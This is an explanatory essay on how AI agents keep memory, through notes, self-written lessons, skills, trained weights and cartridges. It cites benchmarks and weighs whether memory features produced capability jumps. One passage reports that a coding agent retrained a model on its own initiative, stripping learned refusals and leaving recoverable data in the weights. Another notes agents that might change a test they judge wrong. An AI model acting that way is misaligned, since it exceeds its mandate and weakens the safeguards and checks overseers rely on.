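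### What is worth writing down

Some facts about a repository are easier for an agent to look up than for people to keep current in notes. If someone moves the tax calculation to another file, a search will still find it, but a note with the old location will send the agent to the wrong place. Claude Code has a command that checks instruction files and suggests cutting directory layouts, lists of required software and overviews of the program's structure. It keeps pitfalls, reasons for decisions and unusual conventions. This fits what Gloaguen and colleagues found, although Anthropic's command for writing a first instruction file still has the model record conventions and build instructions it finds in the code.

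For the invoicing program, the division might look like this:

| What the agent needs to know | Can it find out without a note? | Best place to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the program calculates tax | Yes, by searching | The code |
| How to start the test database | Usually, after some failed attempts | A setup script or CLAUDE.md |
| That the credit notes are unfinished | Often, from the code and its history | A progress file |
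| That the accountants' export must round differently | No | A note with the reason, and a test |
| What the programmer considers a clean solution | Partly, from code she has accepted | Examples and her corrections |

A test is better than a note for the export because the test fails whenever an agent changes the rounding, even if the agent never opened the note. The note is still useful because without it, an agent might decide that the test is wrong and change it. The last row is the hardest to write down, like the preferences that Patel's video editor has to learn.

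Programmers have been documenting their work for each other for decades, so a coding agent can do a lot without its own memory. Most offices have no such record. The bookkeeper's firm has invoices and emails, but no history that explains why the studio gets a discount and no test that fails when an agent forgets the discount. Notes are likely to help more in offices like this than they did in these experiments, if someone writes down the right things.

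## Agents that save lessons from their own attempts

Few bookkeepers have time to write a handbook for an agent, so an office might let the agent write its own. After each job, the agent could save notes on what worked and what went wrong, then use them to do the next job a little better. Its weights would stay fixed, so any improvement would have to come from the notes. Researchers have built many systems like this since 2023 and usually report gains, but those gains have often shrunk or disappeared when other researchers tested the systems under less favorable conditions.

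### Attempt, judge, write, retrieve

Suppose the studio's website rejects an invoice because it lacks a purchase order number. The agent finds the number in an email, adds it to the invoice and uploads it successfully. It then saves a lesson: "The studio's website needs a purchase order number." Next month the software finds this note and loads it into the context window, and the first upload works.

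*CHIME* (2026) writes the loop as an update rule:

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, τₜ, sₜ)

M is the memory, x the task, τ the record of the attempt and s the result. U is the step that turns these into an updated memory. The loop can go wrong at s, if the agent thinks it succeeded when it failed, or at U, if the agent draws the wrong lesson or damages its old notes.

*Reflexion* (2023) used the loop for repeated attempts at the same task. After each attempt, the model wrote a short account of what had gone wrong, and the software added it to the context for the next attempt. Success on simulated household tasks rose by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds. But trying again helps even without lessons. An agent with a 30 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 66 percent chance of solving it at least once in three independent attempts. *Hippo* (2026) therefore recommends comparing such systems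 with an agent that gets the same number of attempts but saves no lessons.

*Voyager* (2023) saved programs instead of advice. Its agent explored the game Minecraft by writing code, used the game's error messages to correct the code, and stored working programs in a library. It could use them to solve new tasks in a new Minecraft world, where other methods performed poorly.

### One program for a hundred puzzles

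In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) gave models a series of problems without telling them which answers were right. Each model kept a "cheatsheet" of strategies and pieces of code, which it revised as it went. For comparison, the researchers also tested the models with the same detailed instructions but a cheatsheet that stayed empty. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

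| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: plain prompt | Claude: empty cheatsheet | Claude: cheatsheet | GPT-4o: plain prompt | GPT-4o: empty cheatsheet | GPT-4o: cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 12 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 19 | 99 |
| Completing equations | 45 | 56 | 98 | 50 | 88 | 99 |
| Math contest, 2020–24 | 7 | 30 | 41 | 10 | 24 | 25 |
| Graduate-level science | 60 | 60 | 69 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Engineering | 61 | 57 | 68 | 53 | 52 | 51 |

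In the Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers to make 24. With 7, 7, 8 and 11, one answer is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). GPT-4o discovered early that a short Python program could try every combination. It saved the program and used it for nearly all the remaining puzzles. Claude kept doing the arithmetic by hand and never saved a general method.

GPT-4o did learn from experience on the puzzles, but they differ only in their numbers, so one program solves them all. The contest problems vary much more. Claude's score on them rose by 34 points, but 23 of those points came from the instructions, since Claude gained them even with an empty cheatsheet. Memory added about 10 points for Claude and less than 1 for GPT-4o.

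Like Gemini's Kalamang translations, the Game of 24 is a counterexample to Patel's saxophone analogy. GPT-4o could pass on the whole skill because it fits into a few lines of code. For parts of an office job, such as filling in an invoice template, a saved script may likewise be all the experience an agent needs.

### Strategies for using websites

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested lessons on more varied work. The agent did 684 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-sharing site. After each task, a model judged whether the agent had succeeded and wrote down strategies, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the reasoning behind it. For each new task, the software searched these notes by meaning and loaded the closest ones.

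With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate rose from 46.7 to 53.9 percent, and the average task took 7.4 steps instead of 8.8. Two other models gained 8.3 and 4.6 points. Recording lessons from failures also helped. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 46.5 percent of the shopping tasks with lessons from successes alone and 49.7 percent with lessons from both successes and failures.

Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) later repeated the web tests with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and a better harness. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* reports that this agent completed 55.3 percent of the same 684 tasks without any memory, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with ReasoningBank. On the full set of 812 tasks, adding ReasoningBank raised the agent's success rate by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23).

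The order of the tasks mattered more. In the usual order, the easy tasks come first, and the agent without memory succeeds at about 75 percent of the early tasks but fewer than 40 percent of the later ones. An agent with memory can therefore collect sound lessons before the work gets hard. Real offices can't arrange for their easy work to arrive first, and when Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the agent with ReasoningBank did 4.5 points worse on average than the agent without memory.

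Memory also made results less predictable. On the code-sharing site, the best and worst of three identical runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. A chance difference early on can put a lesson into one run's memory but not another's, and their results then diverge.

### A memory that shrank overnight

Some systems, including Dynamic Cheatsheet, have the model rewrite its whole memory after every task. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate everyday apps such as email. After 60 steps, the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. At the next step, the model rewrote the memory as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent achieved with no memory.

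Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. Suzgun and colleagues had noticed a milder form of it. Models are better at reading long texts than at writing them, and sometimes the model wrote only a remark such as "Previous content [...] preserved" instead of copying out its old notes. If the software replaces the old file with the new one, those notes are lost. Compaction loses details in a similar way, but here a single bad rewrite can erase months of lessons.

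The remedy is to update individual items instead of rewriting the whole memory. Zhang and colleagues built a system whose memory is a list of short items, each with an identifying number and counts of how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. After a task, one model call extracts lessons and another proposes changes to particular items. Ordinary code then merges the changes into the list and removes near-duplicates. A new lesson about purchase orders would be added as a separate item, leaving the item about euros unchanged.

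An ablation on AppWorld's normal-difficulty tasks supports this design. The average score was 53.3 without lessons, 56.9 with lessons but no itemized edits, and 70.3 with both. Itemized edits account for almost four fifths of the gain.

### Skills by people and skills by models

Lessons can also be saved as skills, which are folders of instructions for a type of task, often with scripts or worked examples. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills written by people. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent.

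In one task, the agent had to use river data to identify places at risk of flooding. Agents succeeded 2 percent of the time without the skill and 69 percent with it, because the skill named the statistical method that US government hydrologists use and explained how to apply it. Across tasks, skills with short or medium-length instructions added about 20 percentage points, while those with the longest instructions added less than 1, although only five tasks had instructions that long.

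An ordinary office should expect a gain of less than 16.6 points, because reviewers rejected tasks that skills didn't make noticeably easier, and the skills came from the best quarter of those available. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that the benefit dropped substantially when agents had to find and choose the right skills themselves.

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills, and the agents scored 8 to 12 points lower with these than with no skills. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which *SoK* (2026) summarizes, the loss was only 1.3 points with a different set of agents.

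The agent had to write each skill before anyone had attempted the task, so this was not quite a test of learning from experience. Some of the loss was also unrelated to the content of the skills. The researchers examined a dozen runs with large differences between conditions, and in ten of them the agent never opened the skills. In another case, the agent used up its time writing the skill and never finished the task.

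Still, some self-written skills did mislead the agents that used them. One stated confidently that a 3D scan was in millimeters and came with a script to convert the units. The agent ran the script without question and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The skill written by a person had warned against assuming millimeters. (The benchmark's developers later changed the test to accept either reading, so the instructions may have been unclear.)

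### Wrong judgments and wrong lessons

An agent that works alone usually has to decide for itself whether it succeeded. In ReasoningBank's shopping tasks, the judging model was right 72.7 percent of the time. The harm this does depends on how hard the work is. Suppose the judge is equally reliable for successes and failures. If the agent succeeds half the time, 73 percent of the attempts it counts as successes really are. If it succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the share falls to 40 percent:

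0.2 × 0.727 ÷ (0.2 × 0.727 + 0.8 × 0.273) = 0.40

On hard tasks, where an agent needs the most help, its lessons would then be least reliable, because most of the "successful strategies" in memory would come from failed attempts.

Ouyang and colleagues found less harm than this suggests. They simulated judges with different accuracies, and the agent did about equally well with any accuracy from 70 to 90 percent. But the simulated judges made their mistakes at random. A real judge probably makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly, which would fill the memory with wrong lessons that seem to confirm each other.

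Zhang and colleagues saw both outcomes in finance. Without access to correct answers, their system improved at calculations over a series of questions, from 67.5 to 78.5 percent. It got worse at labeling items in financial reports, falling from 70.7 to 67.3 percent. When they planted harmful lessons in the labeling test, the system still beat the model without lessons if one update in five was harmful, but not if every update was.

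An agent can learn the wrong lesson even when it knows whether its attempt succeeded. Ye and colleagues told their agents truthfully whether each attempt had succeeded, so misjudged results can't explain why memory made them perform worse. In one set of tasks, the agent had to find distances and travel times on a map website that sometimes failed to load. When that happened, it estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest path over the surface of a sphere and ignores roads. Some of the estimates were close enough to count as correct, so the agent saved the formula as a good strategy. The earlier it saved this lesson, the more often it later used the formula when it should have used the website's route planner.

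Other lessons recommended connecting to a site's programming interface, although the agent had only a browser. Ye and colleagues tried giving the lesson-writing model more information, including the grading criteria, the website's error messages and a warning against impossible methods. In one shuffled order, this raised success from 49.8 to 52.7 percent, still below the 54.8 percent achieved without memory.

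Two kinds of check would help. The first compares the result with something outside the agent's own report. If the billing agent mistakenly invoices the studio in dollars, the invoice still uploads without an error, so the agent might count it as a success and save the lesson "use the template's default currency". The studio might not complain for three weeks. Comparing the invoice with the studio's contract before saving the lesson would catch the mistake.

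The second check tests the lesson itself. Once the map site was working again, comparing a few haversine estimates with its routes would have shown that the formula was unreliable. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) proposes a system that checks each lesson before saving it, which also keeps the memory smaller. Such checks take time, and some can't be automated. For example, nobody can quickly verify a lesson about what Patel's audience finds interesting.

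### Learning over a long series of tasks

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks in six fields, designed so that experience should help. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic labels. The database stores prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products. An agent that remembers this needs fewer searches for later questions. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

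They ran each system on the same questions with and without its past experience, and measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25 percent. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window, had a gain of 25.4 percent. The next table compares kinds of memory for one model, GPT-5.4.

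| Memory | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in the window | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Codex, with compaction | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| Itemized lessons (Zhang and colleagues) | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| The model's own notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |

The lists of lessons that did well on AppWorld gained less than half as much here as keeping the full history, and they cost more than three times as much. The margins of error are wide, about 9 points either way for the full history. The series were also short, with at most 90 tasks, and the history from a year of work wouldn't fit in the context window. Asawa and colleagues found that systems often kept relying on early, mistaken conclusions even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

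Suzgun and colleagues had found the opposite in 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 27 percent of one year's contest problems when given its full history and 50 percent when given a cheatsheet. The tasks were different, and newer models also make better use of long contexts, which reduces the need to condense experience into lessons.

Two tests from autumn 2026 also found modest gains. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gave agents professional assignments with five levels, each building on the last. Feedback and revision raised completion by a median of 5.3 points across 17 systems. The best system finished all five levels in only 23.3 percent of the assignments. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) gave agents 24 series of related tasks. When Codex could learn from experience, it did better in 10 series, worse in 8 and the same in 6.

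More experience doesn't always help, either. *Hippo* describes a system that kept adding lessons from every attempt without tidying them. Its performance rose at first, then declined, eventually falling below that of an agent with no memory. A short trial could therefore mislead an employer, since an agent might seem to improve steadily in its first month and get worse later.

### Lessons for unfamiliar work

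Most of these gains come from new tasks in a familiar setting. The AppWorld tests used the same apps the agent had practiced with, and Voyager's new world was still Minecraft. Ouyang and colleagues tested a bigger change by using websites from unfamiliar fields. With ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 38.1 percent of individual steps right, up from 35.0 percent without memory, but it completed only 1.7 percent of whole tasks, up from 1.4 percent. They also report better results on tasks that span several websites, but there were only 29 of these, and each model completed just one or two more.

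*EvoMemBench* (2026) found that memory helps most when the current context is insufficient, the task is hard or the stored experience matches how the new task has to be done. Memory can hurt when the agent applies a procedure from one environment in another where it doesn't fit. The billing agent's lesson about purchase orders should help with other clients who use the same invoicing website, but it won't help with a tax return. It could do harm if the agent started holding back invoices from clients who don't use purchase orders.

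Billing is repetitive enough that narrow lessons could still be very useful. But each episode of Patel's podcast has a new guest and topic, so his editor would need to learn something from one episode that improves the next. There is little evidence so far that saved lessons carry over that well.

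## Memory written into the model's weights

Some people think an agent has to learn as people do, by changing the network itself. They don't regard notes as real memory, so they think no improvement in saved lessons will be enough.

### Can a skill be written down?

People learn much of a job without putting it into words. A video editor may cut a pause half a second earlier than she did last year and be unable to explain why. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, wrote that his editors had noticed many small things for themselves. He expects text summaries of such experience to be brittle outside software engineering. A note can pass on only what its writer noticed and could describe. Its reader must then work out how to apply it each time, while a practiced person no longer has to think about it.

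The reply is that a language model, unlike a child reading instructions for a first try at the saxophone, has already learned from more edited text than any editor will ever see. Its notes only have to specify what this employer wants from among the many things it can already do, and a few before-and-after examples can convey a preference that nobody could state as a rule. Gemini's Kalamang translations and GPT-4o's puzzle program show that this sometimes works. Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, goes further, arguing that the limits Patel describes exist only for people who aren't fully using the technology. That may be true of some limits, but it doesn't establish how much a more diligent user could communicate in text.

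An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would take six months of an editor's drafts, with all of Patel's corrections, and use them to prepare two copies of the same model. One copy would get the best notes and examples that a strong model could extract from the record, and the other would train on the record itself. Patel would then rate their edits of new episodes without knowing which copy made each one. If the trained copy won clearly, even excellent notes must leave something out. If the two tied, tacit knowledge would be a weak objection to notes, at least for work with text. But the trained copy could also lose because training had damaged it, which happens easily.

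### How one new fact damages an old one

Finetuning is further training of a finished model. The software measures the model's error on an example and shifts the weights to reduce that error. The same weights hold older knowledge, which the shift can damage.

A model with only two weights can show this. Suppose it describes each client with two numbers, multiplies each number by its corresponding weight and adds the results. A positive total means euros and a negative total means dollars. The bakery, which pays in dollars, is (1, 0), and the studio is (0.8, 0.6).

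| | Weights | Bakery (should be −1) | Studio (should be +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.8 |
| After training on the studio alone | (0.44, 1.08) | +0.44 | +1 |
| After training on both | (−1, 3) | −1 | +1 |

Training on the studio alone corrects the studio's currency, but it also puts the bakery's next invoice in euros. The two clients have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so 80 percent of the studio's correction also applies to the bakery. If they had nothing in common, the bakery's total wouldn't change.

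Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, describe this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, as losing proficiency on old tasks when learning new ones. The standard remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to rehearse old examples along with the new one. But a language model would have to rehearse a sample of everything it knows, and Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) object in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that this sample keeps growing as the model gains experience.

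### Changing 500 slots out of a million

Lin and colleagues tried to reduce the overlap instead. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced part of one of the 22 layers with a table of a million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. For each token, the model looks up only the few slots that match best, so a new fact can go into slots that most other facts don't use.

Some slots help with grammar or other general matters, though, and changing those would do widespread damage. To find the safer ones, the software scores every slot that the model looks up while reading the new fact:

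score = (slot's share of all lookups) × log((B + 1) ÷ (b + 1))

B is the number of batches of ordinary text, 1,000 in the main tests, and b is how many of them used the slot. A slot that every batch used scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The software then changes the 500 slots with the highest scores and nothing else in the model.

The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, such as the name of the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp*, with many paraphrases of each. They then tested its older knowledge with a separate set of questions. Full finetuning, which can change every weight, cut the score on those questions by 89 percent. LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, cut it by 71 percent. Sparse memory finetuning cut it by 11 percent, and the model learned the new facts at least as well as it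 did with the other two methods.

More cautious training doesn't fix the problems with full finetuning. In another test with a simpler training procedure, Lin and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Learning rate in full finetuning | New facts | Older knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
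| 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

Sparse finetuning scored above 0.7 on the new facts. The table also shows that this small model knew little to begin with, since it scored only 0.14 on the older questions after the gentlest training, which presumably changed almost nothing. A strong model has far more knowledge to lose, but it might also have more room to store new facts without losing old ones.

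Lin and colleagues had to train their model with the table in place from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports that adding such tables to existing models also works and causes little forgetting, while the models learned less from full finetuning, which also badly damaged their reasoning.

None of this answers Patel, because the tests measured knowledge of facts. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval is the natural way to handle facts today. They hope their method will eventually let a coding agent improve by learning from its own mistakes, but haven't tested that.

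### Networks that learn as they read

Another approach is to design a network in which some weights keep changing while the model is in use. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, add a small memory network to a language model. In the version that handled long texts best, the model works through a text in segments:

1. It queries the memory network for anything related to the new segment.
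2. It applies attention to the segment together with what the memory network returned.
3. It updates the memory network's weights with the result, then moves on.

The memory network learns to produce the right value for each key, the same kinds of lists that attention uses. Its error is the squared distance between the value it produces and the correct one. If M stands for its weights, the update is:

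Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ × (gradient of the error)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The software uses the gradient to change the weights in a way that reduces the error. The gradient is larger when the text is more surprising, so the first statement that the studio pays in euros would change the weights a lot, while the tenth would barely change them. S carries some of the surprise forward, so the model also remembers what follows a surprising passage. The α term makes old memories fade. If α stayed at 0.01, a memory would keep 37 percent of its strength after 100 updates (0.99¹⁰⁰), but the model adjusts α to suit the text.

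Behrouz and colleagues tested models with 170 to 760 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. When they hid a single item in 16,000 tokens of text, the best version found it 95 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the kind of item. Mamba2, another design that compresses what it reads into a fixed amount of memory, found it at most 5 percent of the time. On a harder test that requires combining facts scattered through very long documents, a small Titans model beat GPT-4, but only the Titans model had been trained on that kind of task.

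*Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent attempt to rebuild the system, confirmed that the memory network helps when software has to split a text into pieces. But updating the memory network while the rest of the model was frozen didn't produce meaningful learning.

*Nested Learning* extends the idea from one memory network to a chain of blocks that update at different speeds. A fast block might change every few hundred tokens and a slow one much less often. If new text overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still hold it, and the fast block can relearn it from there. Behrouz and colleagues trained models of this kind, called Hope, with up to 1.3 billion weights. They also converted existing Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights to this design.

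In the most relevant test, models had to learn two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that simply read the material did reasonably well with either language alone, but its translations got much worse when it had to learn both. Hope with three additional levels of memory learned both and did almost as well as the ordinary model had done with one at a time. Ordinary models were still better at looking up details in a text, scoring 67 percent on one such test compared with Hope's 42 percent.

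Google's announcement said the approach was meant to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. But the paper says the problem isn't solved in general, because a network of limited size has to forget some things to make room for others.

Calling these systems persistent memory is also somewhat misleading. According to *Nested Learning*, what a design like Titans learns while reading is lost when the context ends. The weights change during the session, but the next session starts from the original ones unless somebody saves the changed version. For the bookkeeper, Titans would work more like a very large context window than like an employee who remembers what happened on Monday.

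### A trained cache for one body of text

*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) trains a small key-value cache for a particular body of text and leaves the model's weights unchanged. This cache, called a cartridge, holds far fewer keys and values than an ordinary one, and training adjusts them until the model behaves as though it had the whole text in its context.

The obvious way to do this is to train the cartridge to reproduce the text. That gave nearly perfect recitation with about a hundredth of the memory, but the model did badly on other kinds of questions about the text. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore had the model study:

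1. The software cuts the text into chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens.
2. With one chunk in view, the model asks itself a question or sets itself a task, such as a summary, and responds.
3. The software adjusts the cartridge until the model, without the chunk, makes nearly the same predictions for that conversation as it made with the chunk.
4. In later sessions, the software loads the finished cartridge in place of the text.

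They tested this on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights and on texts of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, including medical records and research papers. On average, cartridges worked as well as reading the full text and used 38.6 times less memory, which let a server produce up to 26.4 times as many tokens per second. Nobody has shown that this ratio holds for the 80-layer model described earlier, but if it did, a year of the bookkeeper's work would need about 100 gigabytes instead of nearly four terabytes.

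Cartridges also did little harm to the model's other abilities. As they grew to about a gigabyte, accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 54.7 to 54.3 percent. Storing the same kind of material with LoRA lowered accuracy to 45.3 percent.

In one of their experiments, a cartridge trained on a 484,000-token Kalamang textbook let the 8-billion-weight model translate about as well as it did after reading a hand-picked 60,000-token selection. Good notes therefore worked about as well as trained memory in this case, though the cartridge had the advantage that nobody had to choose what to keep. As with Gemini's translations, however, a linguist had already put the knowledge into words. The same comparison using Patel's corrections would be much more informative.

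### What deployed products do

As of December 2026, no leading model is known to update its weights for each user or employer. The memory features of ChatGPT, Claude and Codex save text and load it later. *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* (Hornstein) describes First Person Labs, a start-up that thinks models can become more personal than saved text makes them.

Some users' experience does reach the weights, because OpenAI may train future models on their chats. But everyone shares the resulting model, and the training isn't meant to make it remember one client's currency. A business can also finetune an open model on its own records, but the weights are frozen again once training ends.

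More ambitious ideas remain proposals or experiments. Gwern (2025), in *Guardian Angels*, proposes highly personalized models that try to emulate their users' values and preferences. They would use dynamic evaluation, in which a model keeps training on text as it processes it. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks a November paper by Fan and colleagues, in which a model adjusts its own weights, could be a turning point. The researchers tested this by damaging the model and having it repair itself, and larger models did better. Such a repair restores a lost ability, which is different from remembering what happened at work last week.

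### Serving, deleting and testing

A provider can process many customers' requests together because the requests all use the same weights. If every customer had a separate version of the model, the provider would have to store each one and load it whenever that customer sent a request. A full copy of even an 8-billion-weight model takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so copies for a million customers would take 16 million gigabytes.

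Cartridges are much smaller, and existing servers can load them like any other cache, while LoRA requires special software to serve many users efficiently. Training a cartridge still takes far more computation than adding a line to a note file, which takes almost none. Eyuboglu and colleagues needed about half an hour on eight H100 chips for each text. At that rate, updating the cartridges of a thousand offices every night would take 4,000 chip-hours, or 500 chips working for eight hours. The researchers suggest using chips that would otherwise sit idle at night, and expect better software to reduce the training time.

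Information is harder to delete from a model's weights than from notes. If the studio leaves the firm and asks it to erase everything about the studio's finances, the bookkeeper can search her notes for the studio's name and delete what she finds. In a model's weights, Lin and colleagues found that a single fact typically involves 100 to 500 slots, and other facts may use some of the same ones. In Hope, the slower blocks that protect against forgetting could also bring a deleted fact back. The reliable method is to return to a version of the model from before it received any of the studio's data and repeat all later training without that data. Keeping a separate cartridge for each client would make deletion easier, since the firm could delete just the studio's. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that a model can use two cartridges together even if they were trained separately.

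A model that keeps changing is also hard to test. Developers test a model before release, but their results may no longer apply after a month of updates at the bookkeeper's firm. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reports that when a coding agent retrained a model on its own initiative, the training could remove learned refusals and leave information in the weights that others could recover. The firm could rerun a fixed set of test invoices after every update and undo any update that failed, but this would catch only the mistakes someone thought to test for. If each daily update had a 1 percent chance of causing a fault the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault over 250 working days would be 92 percent.

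Trained memory also works only with the model it was trained for. When the firm switches to a better model, it can give that model its notes the same day, but it has to train the new weights or cartridges from the original records. The firm therefore has to keep those records, and the more often models improve, the more often it pays for retraining.

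## Whether usefulness jumped when memory arrived

Companies have sold AI memory in the form of saved text since 2024, though no leading product learns a customer's job by changing its weights. If memory was the missing piece, AI should have suddenly become more useful at some point since then, and that jump should have followed an improvement in memory more closely than it followed any other change.

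### How big a jump would have to be

AI improves so fast that scores rise after almost any release, so a rise counts as a jump only if it clearly exceeds the trend. A reasonable standard is an extra year's worth of usual progress within three months, beyond what the trend predicts. This is lenient, since AI Impacts looked for advances worth roughly ten years of earlier progress.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the score would rise 3.5 points in three months, while a jump would raise it 17.5 points in the same period.

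METR's time horizons are another measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At that rate of doubling, the horizon grows 1.8-fold in three months and tenfold in a year. A jump would multiply it by about 18 in three months, ten times the trend.

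A chart of time horizons can also show a large jump when a model has improved only a little. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The doubling time is more dependable than any single horizon. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent.

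### Five releases and the scores around them

The table compares the best score on Epoch AI's index at the end of each release month with the best score six months earlier and six months later. The last column is one sign of how useful agents were around then.

| Release | Gain in the six months before | Gain in the six months after | Usefulness at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemGPT, October 2023 | 0.0 | 1.4 | No comparable measure |
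| ChatGPT's saved memories, April 2024 | 1.4 | 9.0 | No comparable measure |
| ChatGPT's use of past chats, April 2025 | 10.4 | 3.2 | Experienced developers 19 percent slower with AI |
| Anthropic's memory tool, September 2025 | 5.4 | 8.6 | Best agent completes 2.5 percent of freelance projects |
| ChatGPT's new dreaming, June 2026 | 7.4 | 11.5 by November | Best agent completes 15.8 percent |

None of these gains reaches 17.5 points, even over six months. Progress sped up after some memory releases and slowed after another. The most striking change followed the launch of ChatGPT's saved memories in April 2024, the same month to which Epoch AI dates an acceleration in its index. But the benchmarks don't use ChatGPT's notes about its users, and most of the gain came in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

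One of these, o1-mini, scored 6.6 points above the previous best model, though its score is uncertain by a few points. That is roughly a year's progress for models that don't reason, which have improved by about 6 points a year. This is the closest thing to a jump in the index, and it came from removing a different handicap on Aschenbrenner's list, the lack of time to think. So adding one missing ability can clearly raise scores.

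The index sped up again in 2026. The record rose at about twice the earlier pace, from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, when Epoch AI's newsletter reported the score of Claude Fable 5.2. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's progress from the inside. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

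The agents doing that research may well rely on notes, so memory could have contributed indirectly. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Time horizons also grew faster over the years, but without a jump that matches a memory release. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and saw no very large jumps. These estimates depend on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) revised its task set that January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

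### Why these tests can't show most of memory's value

METR runs each model six times on every task, and the model carries nothing over from one run to the next. The tasks are also self-contained, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each run is therefore like an agent's first invoice for the studio, where even a perfect memory saves nothing because there is no earlier work to remember.

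Long tasks test memory within a session. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only if you know what has already failed. A bigger context window or better compaction could help with that, but notes from last month could not, so steady growth in time horizons neither supports nor refutes the claim that persistent memory makes agents more useful.

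Agents do far worse on measurements of ordinary work, which include the context that benchmarks leave out. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. Naam estimates that the best models of September 2026 should have had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for real work, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. When he compared the same models on both measures, the gap was 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google.

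Missing context could explain part of this gap. METR's outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of its code, so missing context might account for a factor of that size, leaving a factor of roughly 2 to 8 for other causes. Naam emphasizes that real work is messier than work a program can grade. He also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. The comparison gives the missing-piece argument some support, but it can't show how much agents would gain from better notes.

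### Freelance projects

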